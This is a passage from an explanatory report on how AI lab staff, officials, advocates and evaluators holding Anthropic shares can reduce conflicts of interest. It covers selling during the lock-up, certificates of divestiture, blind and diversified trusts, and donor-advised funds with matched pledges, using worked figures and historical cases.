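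The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that staff could still receive from options and other awards. By February 2, holders will have been able to sell only about a tenth of that number. Canelakes notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The lock-up lasts at most 180 days, until May 17, 2027, but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The cofounders' limit is November 18, 2027, but some of their shares are eligible for release around the 180-day mark.

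Securities rules may also make a holder wait, separately from the lock-up contract. Staff who received shares under an exemption called Rule 701 must wait 90 days after the prospectus before using that rule to sell, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, a template prospectus from the law firm Cooley that is not specific to Anthropic. Companies can register many other employee shares so that this wait does not apply.

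Someone who says "I'm locked up" may still be free to sell some of their shares. Outsiders can fairly ask how many shares the person could have sold by now and how many they did sell.

### Taking a policy job during the lock-up

Suppose a former Anthropic employee with $10 million of vested shares sells a tenth of them and joins a federal agency in January 2027. The remaining $9 million counts as a weighted stake of $5.67 million, so a rule that lowered Anthropic's value by 10% would cost the new official $567,000.

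The official can't sell the rest yet and probably can't give it to charity. Lock-up agreements also usually forbid short sales and options that would cancel out the risk. New federal officials who promise to divest normally get about three months. That period would end before the May deadline, so the official may need an extension. Until the sale, the law requires the official to stay out of matters that would affect Anthropic, unless they get a waiver. They could also start the job later, or begin with work that has little to do with AI companies.

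It helps to set the sale dates in advance. US securities rules let a holder who has no inside information give a broker binding instructions to sell on set dates, after a wait of at least 30 days for ordinary employees and 90 for directors and officers. The best time to do this is before starting the government job, because an official may soon know about unannounced rules and could not lawfully trade on that knowledge. Fixed dates stop the official from timing the sale, but they also create an incentive to delay bad news. An official whose shares sell on May 17 would do better if bad news for Anthropic came out on May 18 rather than before the sale.

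Advocates and nonprofit evaluators have no legal duty to step aside, but they can announce the date they will sell their shares and leave the most sensitive work to colleagues until then.

### Tax and the certificate of divestiture

The base case uses a 37% tax rate, which is close to the top combined rate on long-term gains in California (20% federal capital gains tax, a 3.8% federal tax on investment income and 13.3% state income tax). At that rate, the base-case holder would pay $3.7 million.

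The value of restricted stock units counts as wages when the shares arrive, so the employee owes that tax whether or not they sell. Someone who sells the next day has almost no further gain to pay tax on. Tax is therefore a weak reason for someone whose shares arrived last month to keep them, though it is a real consideration for founders and early employees.

Section 1043 of the US tax code lets federal judges and executive branch officers and employees postpone capital gains tax if they have to sell holdings. It also covers spouses and minor or dependent children whose holdings the ethics rules attribute to the official. It excludes members of Congress, their staff, and special government employees, the temporary category that included David Sacks when he sold some of his AI holdings.

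The official must obtain a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before selling, so someone who sells everything the week before starting work loses the benefit. The office issues certificates to executive branch employees if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules, or if a congressional committee requires it as a condition of confirmation. After the sale, the official has 60 days to buy permitted replacements, which are US government bonds or diversified investment funds. A fund that specialises in technology companies does not qualify.

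The official owes tax immediately only on money they do not reinvest. If our holder sold for $10 million and bought $6 million of permitted assets, they would owe 37% of the other $4 million, or $1.48 million. If they reinvested everything, they would owe nothing yet. The new assets take on the old shares' cost for tax purposes, so the postponed gain is taxed when the official sells the new assets.

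The table compares the two cases over ten years. It assumes that the replacement grows by 5% a year, that the tax rate stays the same, and that the state also postpones its share of the tax.

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at the first sale | $3.70 million | none |
| Amount reinvested | $6.30 million | $10.00 million |
| Value after ten years | $10.26 million | $16.29 million |
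| Tax on selling the replacement | $1.47 million | $6.03 million |
| Left after tax | $8.80 million | $10.26 million |

The certificate is therefore worth about $1.47 million to this official after ten years. It could be worth more to their heirs, who under current US law owe no tax on gains that built up before the owner's death.

Policy advocates and nonprofit evaluators get none of this, even if they sell for exactly the same reason. An evaluator employed full-time by a federal agency could qualify, while one who did the same tests at a nonprofit could not. But the tax costs the advocate less than it appears to. Someone who kept the lab shares for ten years, earned the same 5% and then sold would also end up with $10.26 million. So the real cost of selling today is the $1.47 million lost by paying early, and the $3.7 million bill is mostly one that would have arrived anyway. (Donating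 the shares would avoid the tax, but may leave a charitable stake.)

### What to buy instead

Most people who sell would sensibly put the money into a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies, and some of these funds hold shares in the AI labs. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21, 2026. A person who sold Anthropic shares in November and bought a fund that tracks the index will then own a small stake in Anthropic again.

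The size of that stake depends on Anthropic's weight in the index. At $114.44 a share, the company's 13.4 billion outstanding shares are worth about $1.53 trillion, and the 1.13 billion shares sold in the offering are worth about $129 billion. In an index worth $40 trillion, Anthropic's weight would be 3.8% if all outstanding shares counted and 0.3% if only the shares sold in the offering did. Index providers differ in how they treat shares that the public can't yet buy, so a holder would need to check the published weight.

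If our holder puts the $6.3 million left after tax into such a fund, only $241,000 of it would be in Anthropic, even at the higher weight. A 10% fall in the company's value would then cost the holder about $15,000 after tax, compared with $630,000 before the sale.

A strict rule on AI would probably also hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and the parents of other labs. If 40% of the fund were in such companies and they fell by 5%, the fund would lose 2% and the holder would lose about $79,000 after tax. That is an eighth of the original loss, but still a lot of money. Holding Treasury bonds instead would remove nearly all of it. A broad fund seems good enough for most people in AI policy, because it gives them much the same financial interest as anyone else with retirement savings, but the bonds are worth considering for an official who writes the rules.

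### Leaving before the shares vest

An employee whose shares have not vested can give up the stake by resigning, without finding a buyer or paying tax. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months because of concerns about AI safety. His resignation post warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* that employees have to stay six months before any equity vests, so he left with none.

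Coxon said of giving up his shares, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the suspicion that warnings from lab staff are a kind of marketing. Giving up the shares is also better evidence of sincerity than selling them, because a colleague who sold $10 million of shares would have no more stake in Anthropic than Coxon does but would keep $6.3 million.

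But Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. The shares are a weak reason to doubt his warning, because it was about the whole industry and would tend to hurt OpenAI too. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. The shares would matter more if he started to argue that Anthropic in particular was reckless, since damage to Anthropic alone could help OpenAI, its main competitor, and so help him.

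Few people will be able to follow this example. Most staff who develop doubts do so after their first shares have vested, and if they resign then, they lose only their unvested shares.

### Paying safety staff in cash

Companies could avoid the problem by never giving shares to staff who judge safety. Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators in cash (see section 1), and Joe Carlsmith replied to the proposal in detail.

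Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and thought that refusing equity would remove much of it. He thought equity could bias what people believe about a model's safety. It could also lead someone who sees the situation clearly to put shareholders' interests above the world's, especially in a decision as expensive as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI. He saw some value in outsiders being able to tell that staff had no such conflict, but he cared more about whether the bias existed.

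He weighed this against the personal and charitable uses of the money, including projects he could fund himself. He also worried that, under a general norm, safety staff who had to give up equity and received nothing in return would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose to work on capabilities instead. Paying safety staff an equal amount in cash would avoid this, as would paying everyone at the company in cash.

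Equal pay is hard to arrange when the share price rises this fast. An employee who received $1 million of Anthropic shares at the February valuation had perhaps $4 million by the listing, while a colleague who took $1 million in cash still had $1 million. Some safety staff paid in cash would feel cheated, and if the company later tried to make up the difference, it would be linking their pay to the share price again.

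The listing also lets evaluators who are paid in cash buy Anthropic shares on the open market, so cash pay needs to come with a ban on holding them. Even then, the executives who decide whether to release a model would keep their equity, and Carlsmith pointed out that leaders have both the most shares and the most influence. Still, the proposal looks worthwhile for the fairly small group whose job is to say whether a model is dangerous, because executives and, increasingly, governments rely on their reports.

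### What survives a sale

People who sell but stay at the lab usually have unvested awards, which can be worth more than the shares they sold. An employee who sells $2 million of vested shares and expects another $6 million to vest over three years has sold only a quarter of their total stake, or somewhat more if the unvested shares are discounted for the chance that the employee leaves early.

Selling your own shares also leaves you with a financial stake if your spouse keeps theirs. If each partner has $5 million of lab shares and one sells, the household still loses $315,000 when the lab's value falls by 10%. Moving shares from one partner to the other doesn't reduce the household's stake. Giving them to an adult child or a sibling may satisfy the law, but most parents would still care if their children lost a few million dollars.

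The chance of returning to the lab creates a different incentive from owning its shares. A company usually sets a new employee's share award in dollars, so someone who hopes to be rehired gains little from a rise in the share price before then, but does gain from being liked by the lab. That may discourage them from criticising this lab in particular while leaving them free to support rules that would hurt the whole industry. The federal conflict-of-interest statute covers a future employer only once the official is negotiating with it or has an arrangement to work there. A public promise not to work for any lab for several years would help, though it is difficult to enforce.

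Voting power is a weak reason to keep shares in Anthropic, though some safety-minded employees at AI companies may want to keep theirs so that control doesn't pass to investors who care only about profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the cofounders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, intended to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. A person with $10 million of ordinary voting shares at the offer price has less than one vote in 100,000.

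Under the same structure, selling does not always end a person's influence. The cofounders' special share has no claim on the company's profits, so a founder could in principle sell every other share and still help to control the company. A person can also vote shares that someone else owns. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities. Judging a founder's claim to have divested therefore involves checking their votes as well as their financial stake.

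### Blanket bans

Some institutions forbid certain holdings so that they don't have to judge each conflict separately. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, tried this in February 2005 after newspaper reports about its scientists' consulting work for drug companies. The first version of the rule required about 6,000 employees to sell all their shares in drug, biotechnology and similar companies, and limited most others to $15,000 in any one company. It also covered their spouses and minor children.

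Scientists objected strongly. One institute director said he would leave because of the rule, and a newly chosen director of another institute delayed his arrival. In August NIH narrowed the limits on shareholdings to about 200 senior officials, who could keep up to $15,000 in each company, but it kept the ban on consulting for industry. Many scientists still called the rules too strict and said in surveys that they might look for other jobs, though saying so is much easier than leaving. The threatened departures show that a broad ban can make recruitment harder, but they give little idea of how many good people a narrower ban would drive away, particularly since the consulting ban also cost some scientists income.

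The Federal Reserve adopted a similar ban in 2022, after two regional presidents resigned following reports about their trading during the pandemic. Senior officials may no longer own individual shares or funds that focus on one industry. They must give 45 days' notice before trading other investments and hold what they buy for at least a year. The rules also cover their spouses and minor children. The effect on recruitment is hard to measure, because people who turn down such jobs rarely say why publicly. The Fed has continued to fill its senior posts, but they carry unusual prestige, and a small AI office would have less to offer someone with $10 million of lab shares.

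A ban on holding shares in AI labs should cover only people with real influence over the labs and give them time to comply. The Fed gives new officials six months to sell. An Anthropic employee who took office on the day of the listing could just meet that deadline, but a cofounder would need about six months more.

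## Placing the shares in a blind trust

An owner who can't sell shares yet, or doesn't want to choose when to sell, can put them in a blind trust and let the trustee decide. The owner still gets the money but is supposed to stop knowing what the trust holds. That takes time, because at first the trust holds exactly what the owner put in.

### How a federal official sets one up

US law recognises two kinds of "qualified" trust, blind and diversified, under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. The detailed rules are in the eCFR's *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018). An official who wants a blind trust takes these steps:

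1. The official contacts the Office of Government Ethics before doing anything else.
2. The official interviews possible trustees. They can mention a preference for income or growth, but can't ask for a particular split between stocks and bonds or choose an industry.
3. The chosen trustee sends the office a letter about its dealings with the official, the official's spouse and any minor or dependent children. The office checks that it is independent of them all.
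4. The official's lawyer drafts the agreement from the office's model and attaches a list of the assets going in.
5. The office certifies the draft. The official and the trustee then sign it, and the official transfers the assets.

The trustee must be a bank or investment adviser in which no one person owns more than a 10% stake. The statute also allows an individual lawyer, accountant or broker, but the office accepts one only in cases of compelling need, so a family lawyer usually can't serve.

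After that, the owner and the trustee may communicate about the trust only in writing, and the office must approve each message in advance. The owner may ask for cash, describe general financial needs, or tell the trustee that a new law forbids a holding. The owner may also order the trustee to sell all of an original asset if it conflicts with duties the owner took on later. The trustee reports the trust's total value every quarter and its income every year, without naming any asset.

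### The shares that the owner put in

The conflict-of-interest laws still apply to each asset the owner put in the trust, because the owner knows about it and could favour it. They stop applying to that asset once the trustee gives notice that it has sold all of it, or that the remainder is worth less than $1,000. The laws do not apply to anything the trustee buys later.

In the base case from section 1, an official puts $10 million of lab shares into the trust, and a new rule would lower the lab's value by 10%.

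| | Lab shares in the trust | Owner's loss from the rule | Has the trustee given notice? | Do the shares still count as a conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $10 million | $630,000 | no | yes |
| Half sold | $5 million | $315,000 | no | yes |
| All sold | none | none | yes | no |

On the first day, the trust does not change the official's incentives. Once the trustee has sold half the shares, the official has half as much to lose but does not know it, because the Office of Government Ethics' *Model Qualified Blind Trust Provisions* (2025) forbid the trustee to reveal a partial sale. The trustee reports only when a holding has been sold completely or its value falls below $1,000. A trustee with nine Anthropic shares left, worth about $1,030 at the December 4 price of $114.44, would still have nothing to report.

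This secrecy is useful for what the trustee buys later but counterproductive for the original shares, because people respond to the stake they think they have. If half the shares have been sold, the rule would lose the owner $315,000, but an owner who gives even odds to "nothing sold" and "half sold" expects to lose $472,500. The owner can guess a little from the quarterly reports. If the lab's shares and the trust's value both rise 20% in a quarter, the trustee has probably sold nothing. But an owner who was told about each sale would lose the incentive as quickly as the trustee sold the shares.

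Once the trustee has sold the original shares, the official has a trust worth about $6.3 million after tax and can only guess what it holds. The trustee could buy shares in the same lab again, unless a law or the trust agreement forbids the official to hold them. An official who didn't know about the purchase would have no reason to favour the lab, though outsiders might not find that reassuring.

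### Diversified trusts

A qualified diversified trust avoids the problem of original assets by excluding large holdings from the start. Every asset must be easy to sell, no company may make up more than 5% of the total, and no economic sector may make up more than 20%. The official also can't include companies with substantial activities in their main area of responsibility. In return, the conflict-of-interest laws don't apply to the trust's assets from the first day. *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (Office of Government Ethics, 2012) explains that the trustee keeps later purchases secret here too.

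Someone with $10 million of Anthropic shares would need a portfolio of at least $200 million to stay within the 5% limit, and an official who works mainly on AI could not put any Anthropic shares in the trust. So the diversified trust suits people who have already sold their lab shares, or who never had many.

### Shares that a trustee cannot sell

A blind trust can hide an official's holdings from them only if the trustee can sell the original assets. Those assets must be free of restrictions on sale, unless the trust agreement describes the restrictions and the ethics office approves them. An Anthropic employee who joined the government in January 2027 would need that approval for most of their shares, and might need the company's permission to transfer them. The trustee would have to wait for the same release dates as other holders before selling. Until the spring, the official would know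 almost exactly what the trust held and could read its value in the news every day.

Stakes in private companies can remain unsellable for years, and in two recent disputes over AI officials, a trustee would have had little to sell. In one, Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, reported from leaked documents that Suzanne Ashman, who runs the British government's £640 million Sovereign AI fund, still has carried interest in 17 investment vehicles from her earlier career in venture capital. Three are tied to investments in CuspAI and Olix, AI companies that her fund also backs. A trustee could hold these interests for her, but she would still know which companies had to do well for them to pay out.

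The other dispute concerned Ha Jung-woo, formerly the South Korean president's senior secretary for AI. In 2021, before he took that job, the AI company Upstage granted him 10,000 shares with a six-year holding period, according to Digital Today's *Upstage says Ha Jung-woo share return followed contractual procedure*. Critics later questioned how he had disposed of them. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage* reported that the company denied "parking" shares for him and said 4,444 of them had returned to it automatically because they had not vested. A trustee could not have sold those shares before they vested.

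### Bill Frist's hospital shares

Elected officials in the US can choose whether to use a blind trust. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that members of Congress, the president and the vice president have no statutory duty to recuse themselves, and that the law relies mainly on disclosure. President Trump has not used a blind trust and has continued to trade stocks in office while his family's business has become more involved in AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026).

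Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader from 2003 to 2007, held shares in HCA, a hospital chain founded by his father and brother. He put them into a blind trust in 1999, although Senate rules did not require it (Los Angeles Times' *Frist’s Sale of Stocks Reviewed*). When an interviewer asked in January 2003 whether he should sell the shares, he replied that as far as he knew he owned no HCA stock. But CBS News' *Frist Was Updated On Blind Trust* reported that trustees had written to him nearly two dozen times between 2001 and July 2005, listing assets added to the trusts and assets sold.

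His spokesman said the letters complied with federal law and Senate rules. Some notice is normal, and the Senate Ethics Committee's *Qualified Blind Trusts Guide* includes a model letter for an asset that the trustee has sold or that is worth less than $1,000. But an owner who is told each time the trust disposes of an original holding can infer that it still has at least some of the others.

On June 13, 2005, Frist told the trustee to sell all his family's HCA shares, when the price was near its 52-week peak of $58.40. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that the trustee confirmed the sale in letters dated July 1 and July 8, without giving its date. HCA issued a disappointing forecast about two weeks after the sale, and the shares fell almost 16% by mid-July, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents say Frist was updated on blind trusts*. Someone who sold $10 million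 of shares before such a fall would avoid a loss of about $1.6 million before tax.

The Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors investigated Frist's sale for 18 months and closed the case in 2007 without charges, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No charges as Frist stock inquiry ends* (2007). Frist said he had sold only to remove the appearance of a conflict. Law Journal Newsletters' *'Just Trust Me'* (2006) had predicted that the case would depend on a securities rule about trading "on the basis of" inside information. Because Frist ordered the sale himself, investigators had to find out what he knew on June 13, which would hardly have mattered if the trustee had decided to sell.

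The power to order a sale therefore deprived Frist of much of the protection that a blind trust should give. The federal model also allows such orders, but only when new duties create a conflict and the ethics office approves in writing. People who put lab shares into a trust would be better off giving up that power or ordering the sale on the first day.

### Mark Carney's Brookfield holdings

Mark Carney chaired Brookfield Asset Management, a large investment company, before he became Canada's prime minister in March 2025. Canadian law is more lenient than the US rule on original assets because it treats putting assets into an approved blind trust as a way of divesting them. Carney used such a trust, and in July 2025 he also agreed to a conflict screen, under which officials keep certain matters away from him. The screen lists 103 companies and covers both Brookfield and the payments company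 Stripe (stephentaylor.ca's *Mark Carney's ethics screen has a huge hole* (2026)).

The ethics commissioner, Konrad von Finckenstein, acknowledged in the House of Commons ethics committee's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2026) that Carney knew what he had put into the trust and could profit from decisions that raised its value. He gave this as the reason for the screen, and so in effect accepted the logic of the US rule, since a trust that had really removed Carney's interest in Brookfield would not have needed a screen.

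Critics focused on Carney's stock options. Duff Conacher of Democracy Watch, a campaign group, testified that Carney knew he had Brookfield options until 2033. A Brookfield executive confirmed that such options gain value when the share price rises, including for former employees who hold them. Democracy Watch's *More Key Information to Close Unethical Loopholes* (2026) cites the company's testimony as confirmation that the trust is not blind. Carney's defenders replied that the trustee may have sold some of the assets by now, and that Carney has no control over them. Both points are fair, but neither means that Carney has stopped caring about Brookfield's share price. Options are also hard for a trustee to sell, because companies rarely let employees transfer them to anyone else, and many AI lab employees hold options with the same restriction.

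In April 2026 the committee recommended that prime ministers sell all such assets within 60 days of taking office, because "placement in a blind trust does not constitute true divestment". Members from Carney's Liberal Party dissented, objecting that the majority had designed the rule around one person. The political scientist Andrew Stark had suggested a compromise in which the trustee must sell the original assets and reinvest the money, and the official stays out of related decisions until that has happened. This seems the most sensible option for people with lab shares, because it allows for a lock-up without letting them keep the stake indefinitely.

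No AI official's blind trust seems to have had this much public scrutiny.

### Do blind trusts change decisions?

The Canadian committee heard many opinions on this but very little data. Ontario's integrity commissioner, Cathryn Motherwell, said that eight ministers there had trusts without screens and that she had seen no evidence that trusts fail. Her counterpart in Quebec, where five ministers had them, said much the same. These commissioners see the trusts' accounts and would probably notice a trustee taking orders from a minister. But when a minister helps a company, they may be unable to tell whether the minister did so because of still owning it or because of believing it deserves help. There is therefore little evidence that blind trusts change decisions, and the lack of reported problems is weaker evidence that they work than it seems.

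Researchers may be able to run a better test by comparing how legislators voted on matters affecting a company before and after their trustee notified them that they no longer owned its shares. These notices are usually on public file. The trustee normally decides when to sell, whereas the legislators in section 2 decided for themselves, which made their behaviour hard to interpret. The test would work less well for executive branch officials, who should stay out of those matters until the notice arrives.

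The case for blind trusts is stronger when it comes to trading. An official who knows about an unannounced AI rule can't profit from that knowledge if somebody else makes every trade without consulting them. Sheldon Cohen, Vice President Walter Mondale's trustee, told CBS News that Mondale "had no idea what I was holding".

A trust also spares the owner from choosing when to sell. Anthropic's price has swung so widely that an official who happened to sell near the top would have to explain the timing. Setting the sale dates in advance also solves this problem, but it gives the official a reason to want bad news delayed until after those dates. A trust avoids this because the owner doesn't know when the shares will be sold.

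Finally, a trustee may end the stake by diversifying. At a steady price, a trustee who sold $1 million of the base-case shares each month would finish in ten months. But the US rules don't require the trustee to diversify, and according to two witnesses in Canada, the commissioner had acknowledged that the contents of blind trusts don't change often. An owner who wants the stake to end therefore can't count on the trustee to sell.

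### A private version for advocates and evaluators

The Office of Government Ethics certifies trusts only for executive branch employees, their spouses and their minor or dependent children. Anyone else can sign a private agreement on similar terms. Maryland Matters (2023) published the trust agreement of Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, and its wording is very close to the federal model.

The ethics office's supervision is harder to replace. The office approves messages in advance, receives copies of the trustee's reports and can inspect the trust's books. It can also revoke a trust's certification, and people who break the rules face civil penalties. If a private owner phones the trustee to ask about the shares, probably nobody else will know. An outside law or accounting firm could do part of the office's job by approving messages and confirming each year that it knows of no others. The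 board of the advocate's employer is less suitable than it looks, because a policy group that depends on donations of lab shares has its own stake.

A private agreement should also be stricter than the federal model, which the owner can revoke. It could run for a fixed term, require the trustee to sell every lab share within, say, 60 days of the end of the lock-up, and forbid the trustee from buying shares in any lab. The trustee could tell the owner about each sale and announce publicly when the last share is sold. In the base case, the owner would still have $630,000 at risk from the rule until the sales began, and nothing at risk by the deadline.

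Most advocates who can already sell their shares don't need a blind trust, because selling the shares themselves avoids the trustee's fees. A trust makes more sense for an evaluator who tests unreleased models. Bad test results could move a lab's share price, and someone who knows them may not be able to sell lawfully until they are public. A trustee who doesn't know the results could keep selling, provided the evaluator set up the trust before starting the tests.

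## Giving or pledging the shares through a donor-advised fund

Giving lab shares to charity removes the donor's personal stake, whereas the owner of a blind trust still gets the money in the end. A conflict of interest can remain after the gift, although donors and their colleagues often assume otherwise, because the donor may care a great deal about what the charity can afford. At Anthropic, the charitable stake can be much larger than the personal stake it replaced, because the company adds up to three shares for every share that an employee pledges.

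### Statements, pledges and gifts

People describe three quite different acts as giving shares away.

| Act | Who owns the shares | Can the person take them back? | Whose loss if the lab's value falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable statement of intent | the person | yes, at any time | the person's |
| Binding pledge | the person, until the transfer | only by breaking a contract | mostly the charity's |
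| Completed gift | the charity | no | the charity's |

Anthropic's seven cofounders can revoke their promises to give away 80% of their equity (see section 1), and Canelakes reports that they have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price, which implies that the founders own about $140 billion of shares, or $20 billion each on average.

Before that average founder transfers anything, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost them $1.26 billion after tax, using the 37% rate from section 1. After giving away the full 80%, they would have $4 billion of shares left and the same fall would cost them $252 million, which is 400 times the loss in the base case. A founder who honours the pledge completely will therefore still have a very large personal stake.

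Some founders may already think of the money as gone, which would bring their incentives closer to those of someone who has completed the gift. Outsiders can't check this, and the record of other rich donors is discouraging. The Giving Pledge is a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their fortunes. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), from the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of concentrated wealth, found that eight of the 22 signatories who had died had kept the promise. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people who made money from AI to give with more urgency.

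A binding pledge is stronger. US states differ on when a court will enforce a promise to charity, but courts in many states consider whether the donor received something in return or someone relied on the promise. Enforcement is more likely if the employer adds its own shares because of the pledge. The employee still owns the pledged shares and can usually vote them, but can no longer plan to spend the proceeds.

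Companies can also announce gifts that they still control. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into its Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned company, which lets Anthropic switch between forms of giving. No independent charity owns the shares yet.

### How a donor-advised fund works

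Most employees who give shares use a donor-advised fund rather than setting up their own charity. The donor opens an account at a public charity, called the sponsor, and transfers the shares to it. Anthropic works with several sponsors, including Daffy. To claim a tax deduction, the donor needs a written statement from the sponsor that it has exclusive legal control of the shares. After that, the donor can only recommend investments and grants.

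Sponsors follow most of their donors' recommendations, because donors would otherwise take their next gift elsewhere. But the donor can't get the shares back, and US tax law penalises grants that give the donor more than a trivial benefit. The money can't go to a political campaign either. The Anthropic employee who described a binding pledge in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay wondered whether making it had been a mistake, because political giving might do more good than the tax advantages and the match combined.

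The sponsor also decides when to sell. In December 2017, the hedge fund managers Malcolm and Emily Fairbairn gave about 1.9 million shares of Energous, a small technology company, to Fidelity Charitable, the largest sponsor in the US. Fidelity Charitable sold all of them in a few hours on the last trading day of the year, and the share price fell sharply. The Fairbairns sued, saying the charity had promised to sell gradually and to let them advise on the price. In *Fairbairn v. Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund* (2021), a federal court in California ruled for the charity.

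The Fairbairns wanted a slow sale at a good price, as many donors would. The charity's quick sale would have been ideal for someone trying to sever a stake in a lab. Some sponsors sell all publicly traded shares on arrival, while others will keep them if the donor asks, so the choice of sponsor can affect how soon the shares are sold.

A donor who has held the shares for more than a year can generally deduct their full market value from taxable income, and nobody pays tax on the gain. The deduction for such gifts can't exceed 30% of the donor's income in any year, but the donor can deduct the rest over the next five years. Since 2026, each deducted dollar has saved the highest earners at most 35 cents of federal income tax.

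Under these limits, an employee who earns $1 million a year and gives away $5 million of shares can deduct $300,000 in each of six years, or $1.8 million in total, and loses the rest of the deduction. Selling other shares in the year of the gift would raise the employee's income and let them deduct more.

Federal law doesn't require a donor-advised fund to pay out anything in a given year, whereas a private foundation must generally distribute about 5% of its assets. Critics object that donors get the tax deduction immediately while charities may wait decades for the money. According to the National Philanthropic Trust, itself a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, the funds together pay out more than 20% of their assets a year, but many individual accounts could still pay nothing.

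A payout rule would get money to charities sooner, but it would do little about conflicts of interest. The donor would have no stake in the lab if the fund sold its lab shares on the first day, even if it then made no grants for 20 years. If the fund instead paid out 20% a year and kept the rest in lab shares, the donor would still have a large stake for several years.

### Anthropic's matched pledges

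About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, according to plan documents that Canelakes read. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer employees pledge. The employee in the LessWrong discussion said the limits were half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later employee's.

TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of shares and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, or $2.30 of company shares for each dollar pledged. If everyone gets one of the two rates, about 65% of the pledges by value must come from early staff, who get the higher rate. They are also the people most likely to hold senior jobs at the lab or to have left for influential ones elsewhere.

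The company pays the match in non-voting Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally convert to ordinary voting shares when the owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price. Other shareholders bear the cost. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported that the company recorded a large non-cash expense for charitable giving in the figures it showed to prospective investors.

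Donors sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo found that the two charities whose shares Dario Amodei votes (see section 3) gave him proxies they can't revoke.

Because of the lock-up, most of the pledged money has yet to move. Anyone at Anthropic who says they have "donated" half their equity has probably only pledged it, and it is reasonable to ask whether the pledge is binding and how many shares a charity already owns.

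### How a match changes the stake

Suppose the person in the base case pledges half of their $10 million of Anthropic shares and receives the 3-for-1 match. They keep $5 million, and the other $5 million goes to a donor-advised fund. The company adds $15 million to the fund, which then owns $20 million. Together the person and the fund own $25 million of shares, up from $10 million.

If a new rule lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, the holder would lose $315,000 after tax and the fund would lose $2 million. If the holder values a charitable dollar at w personal dollars, the weighted loss is $315,000 plus w times $2 million, which exceeds the original $630,000 once w passes about 0.16.

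A newer employee might pledge a quarter of the same holding with a 1-for-1 match. The personal loss is then $472,500. The fund owns $5 million in shares and loses $500,000, so the weighted loss exceeds the original figure once w is above about 0.32.

| w | No pledge | A quarter pledged, matched 1 for 1 | Half pledged, matched 3 for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $630,000 | $472,500 | $315,000 |
| 0.1 | $630,000 | $522,500 | $515,000 |
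| 0.25 | $630,000 | $597,500 | $815,000 |
| 0.5 | $630,000 | $722,500 | $1,315,000 |
| 1 | $630,000 | $972,500 | $2,315,000 |

The threshold does not depend on how much the person pledges. If the company adds m shares for each one pledged, a pledge increases the weighted stake whenever

w × (1 + m) > k

where k is the fraction of a sale that the holder would keep after tax, here 0.63. Without a match the threshold is 0.63, with a 1-for-1 match it is 0.315, and with a 3-for-1 match it is 0.1575. A person is above the lowest threshold if they would give up $1 of their own spending to get $6 to the charity of their choice. Many people who took a job at a lab partly in order to fund good causes would accept that trade without much thought.

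Pledging $1 of shares costs the holder 63 cents of spending money and, with the 3-for-1 match, sends $4 to charity. For a holder who wants only to do good with the money, the pledge is worthwhile if $4 of charity is worth more to them than 63 cents of spending money, which is true when w is above 0.1575. This is the same condition as before, so people who pledge purely because they care about the cause end up with a larger weighted stake than they started with, and the increase is greater the more they care.

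A pledge can reduce the stake of someone with other motives. If the tax deduction is worth 35 cents for each dollar given, the 3-for-1 pledge is attractive to anyone whose w is above 0.07. Donors between 0.07 and 0.16 would make the pledge and then have less to lose from the rule. So would employees who care little about charity and pledge mainly because their colleagues do. This is slightly perverse, because outsiders would probably trust the more devoted donor more.

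If someone had always intended to give half the shares away, their weighted loss before any match was $315,000 plus w times $500,000, not $630,000. With w at 0.5, that is $565,000. The pledge doesn't change their personal stake, because they never planned to spend that half, so the programme can only increase what they stand to lose. The match raises their loss to $1,315,000.

Employees need not refuse the match. Refusing it would cost charities $15 million in this example, and the holder can remove the additional stake fairly easily once the fund is free to sell.

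### Ending the charitable stake

The charitable stake ends when the fund sells the lab shares. If the fund in the example sells half of its $20 million of shares, a 10% fall costs it $1 million instead of $2 million. If it sells everything and buys Treasury bonds, the fall costs it nothing. If it buys a broad index fund instead, it keeps a small indirect holding. At the 3.8% weight calculated in section 3, that holding would be $760,000 of Anthropic shares, and the same fall would cost the fund $76,000.

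Federal law limits how much of a business a donor-advised fund may own, but it will rarely force the fund to sell the shares. The limit generally takes effect only when the fund, the donor and the donor's family together hold more than 20% of the company, and no Anthropic employee is close to that threshold.

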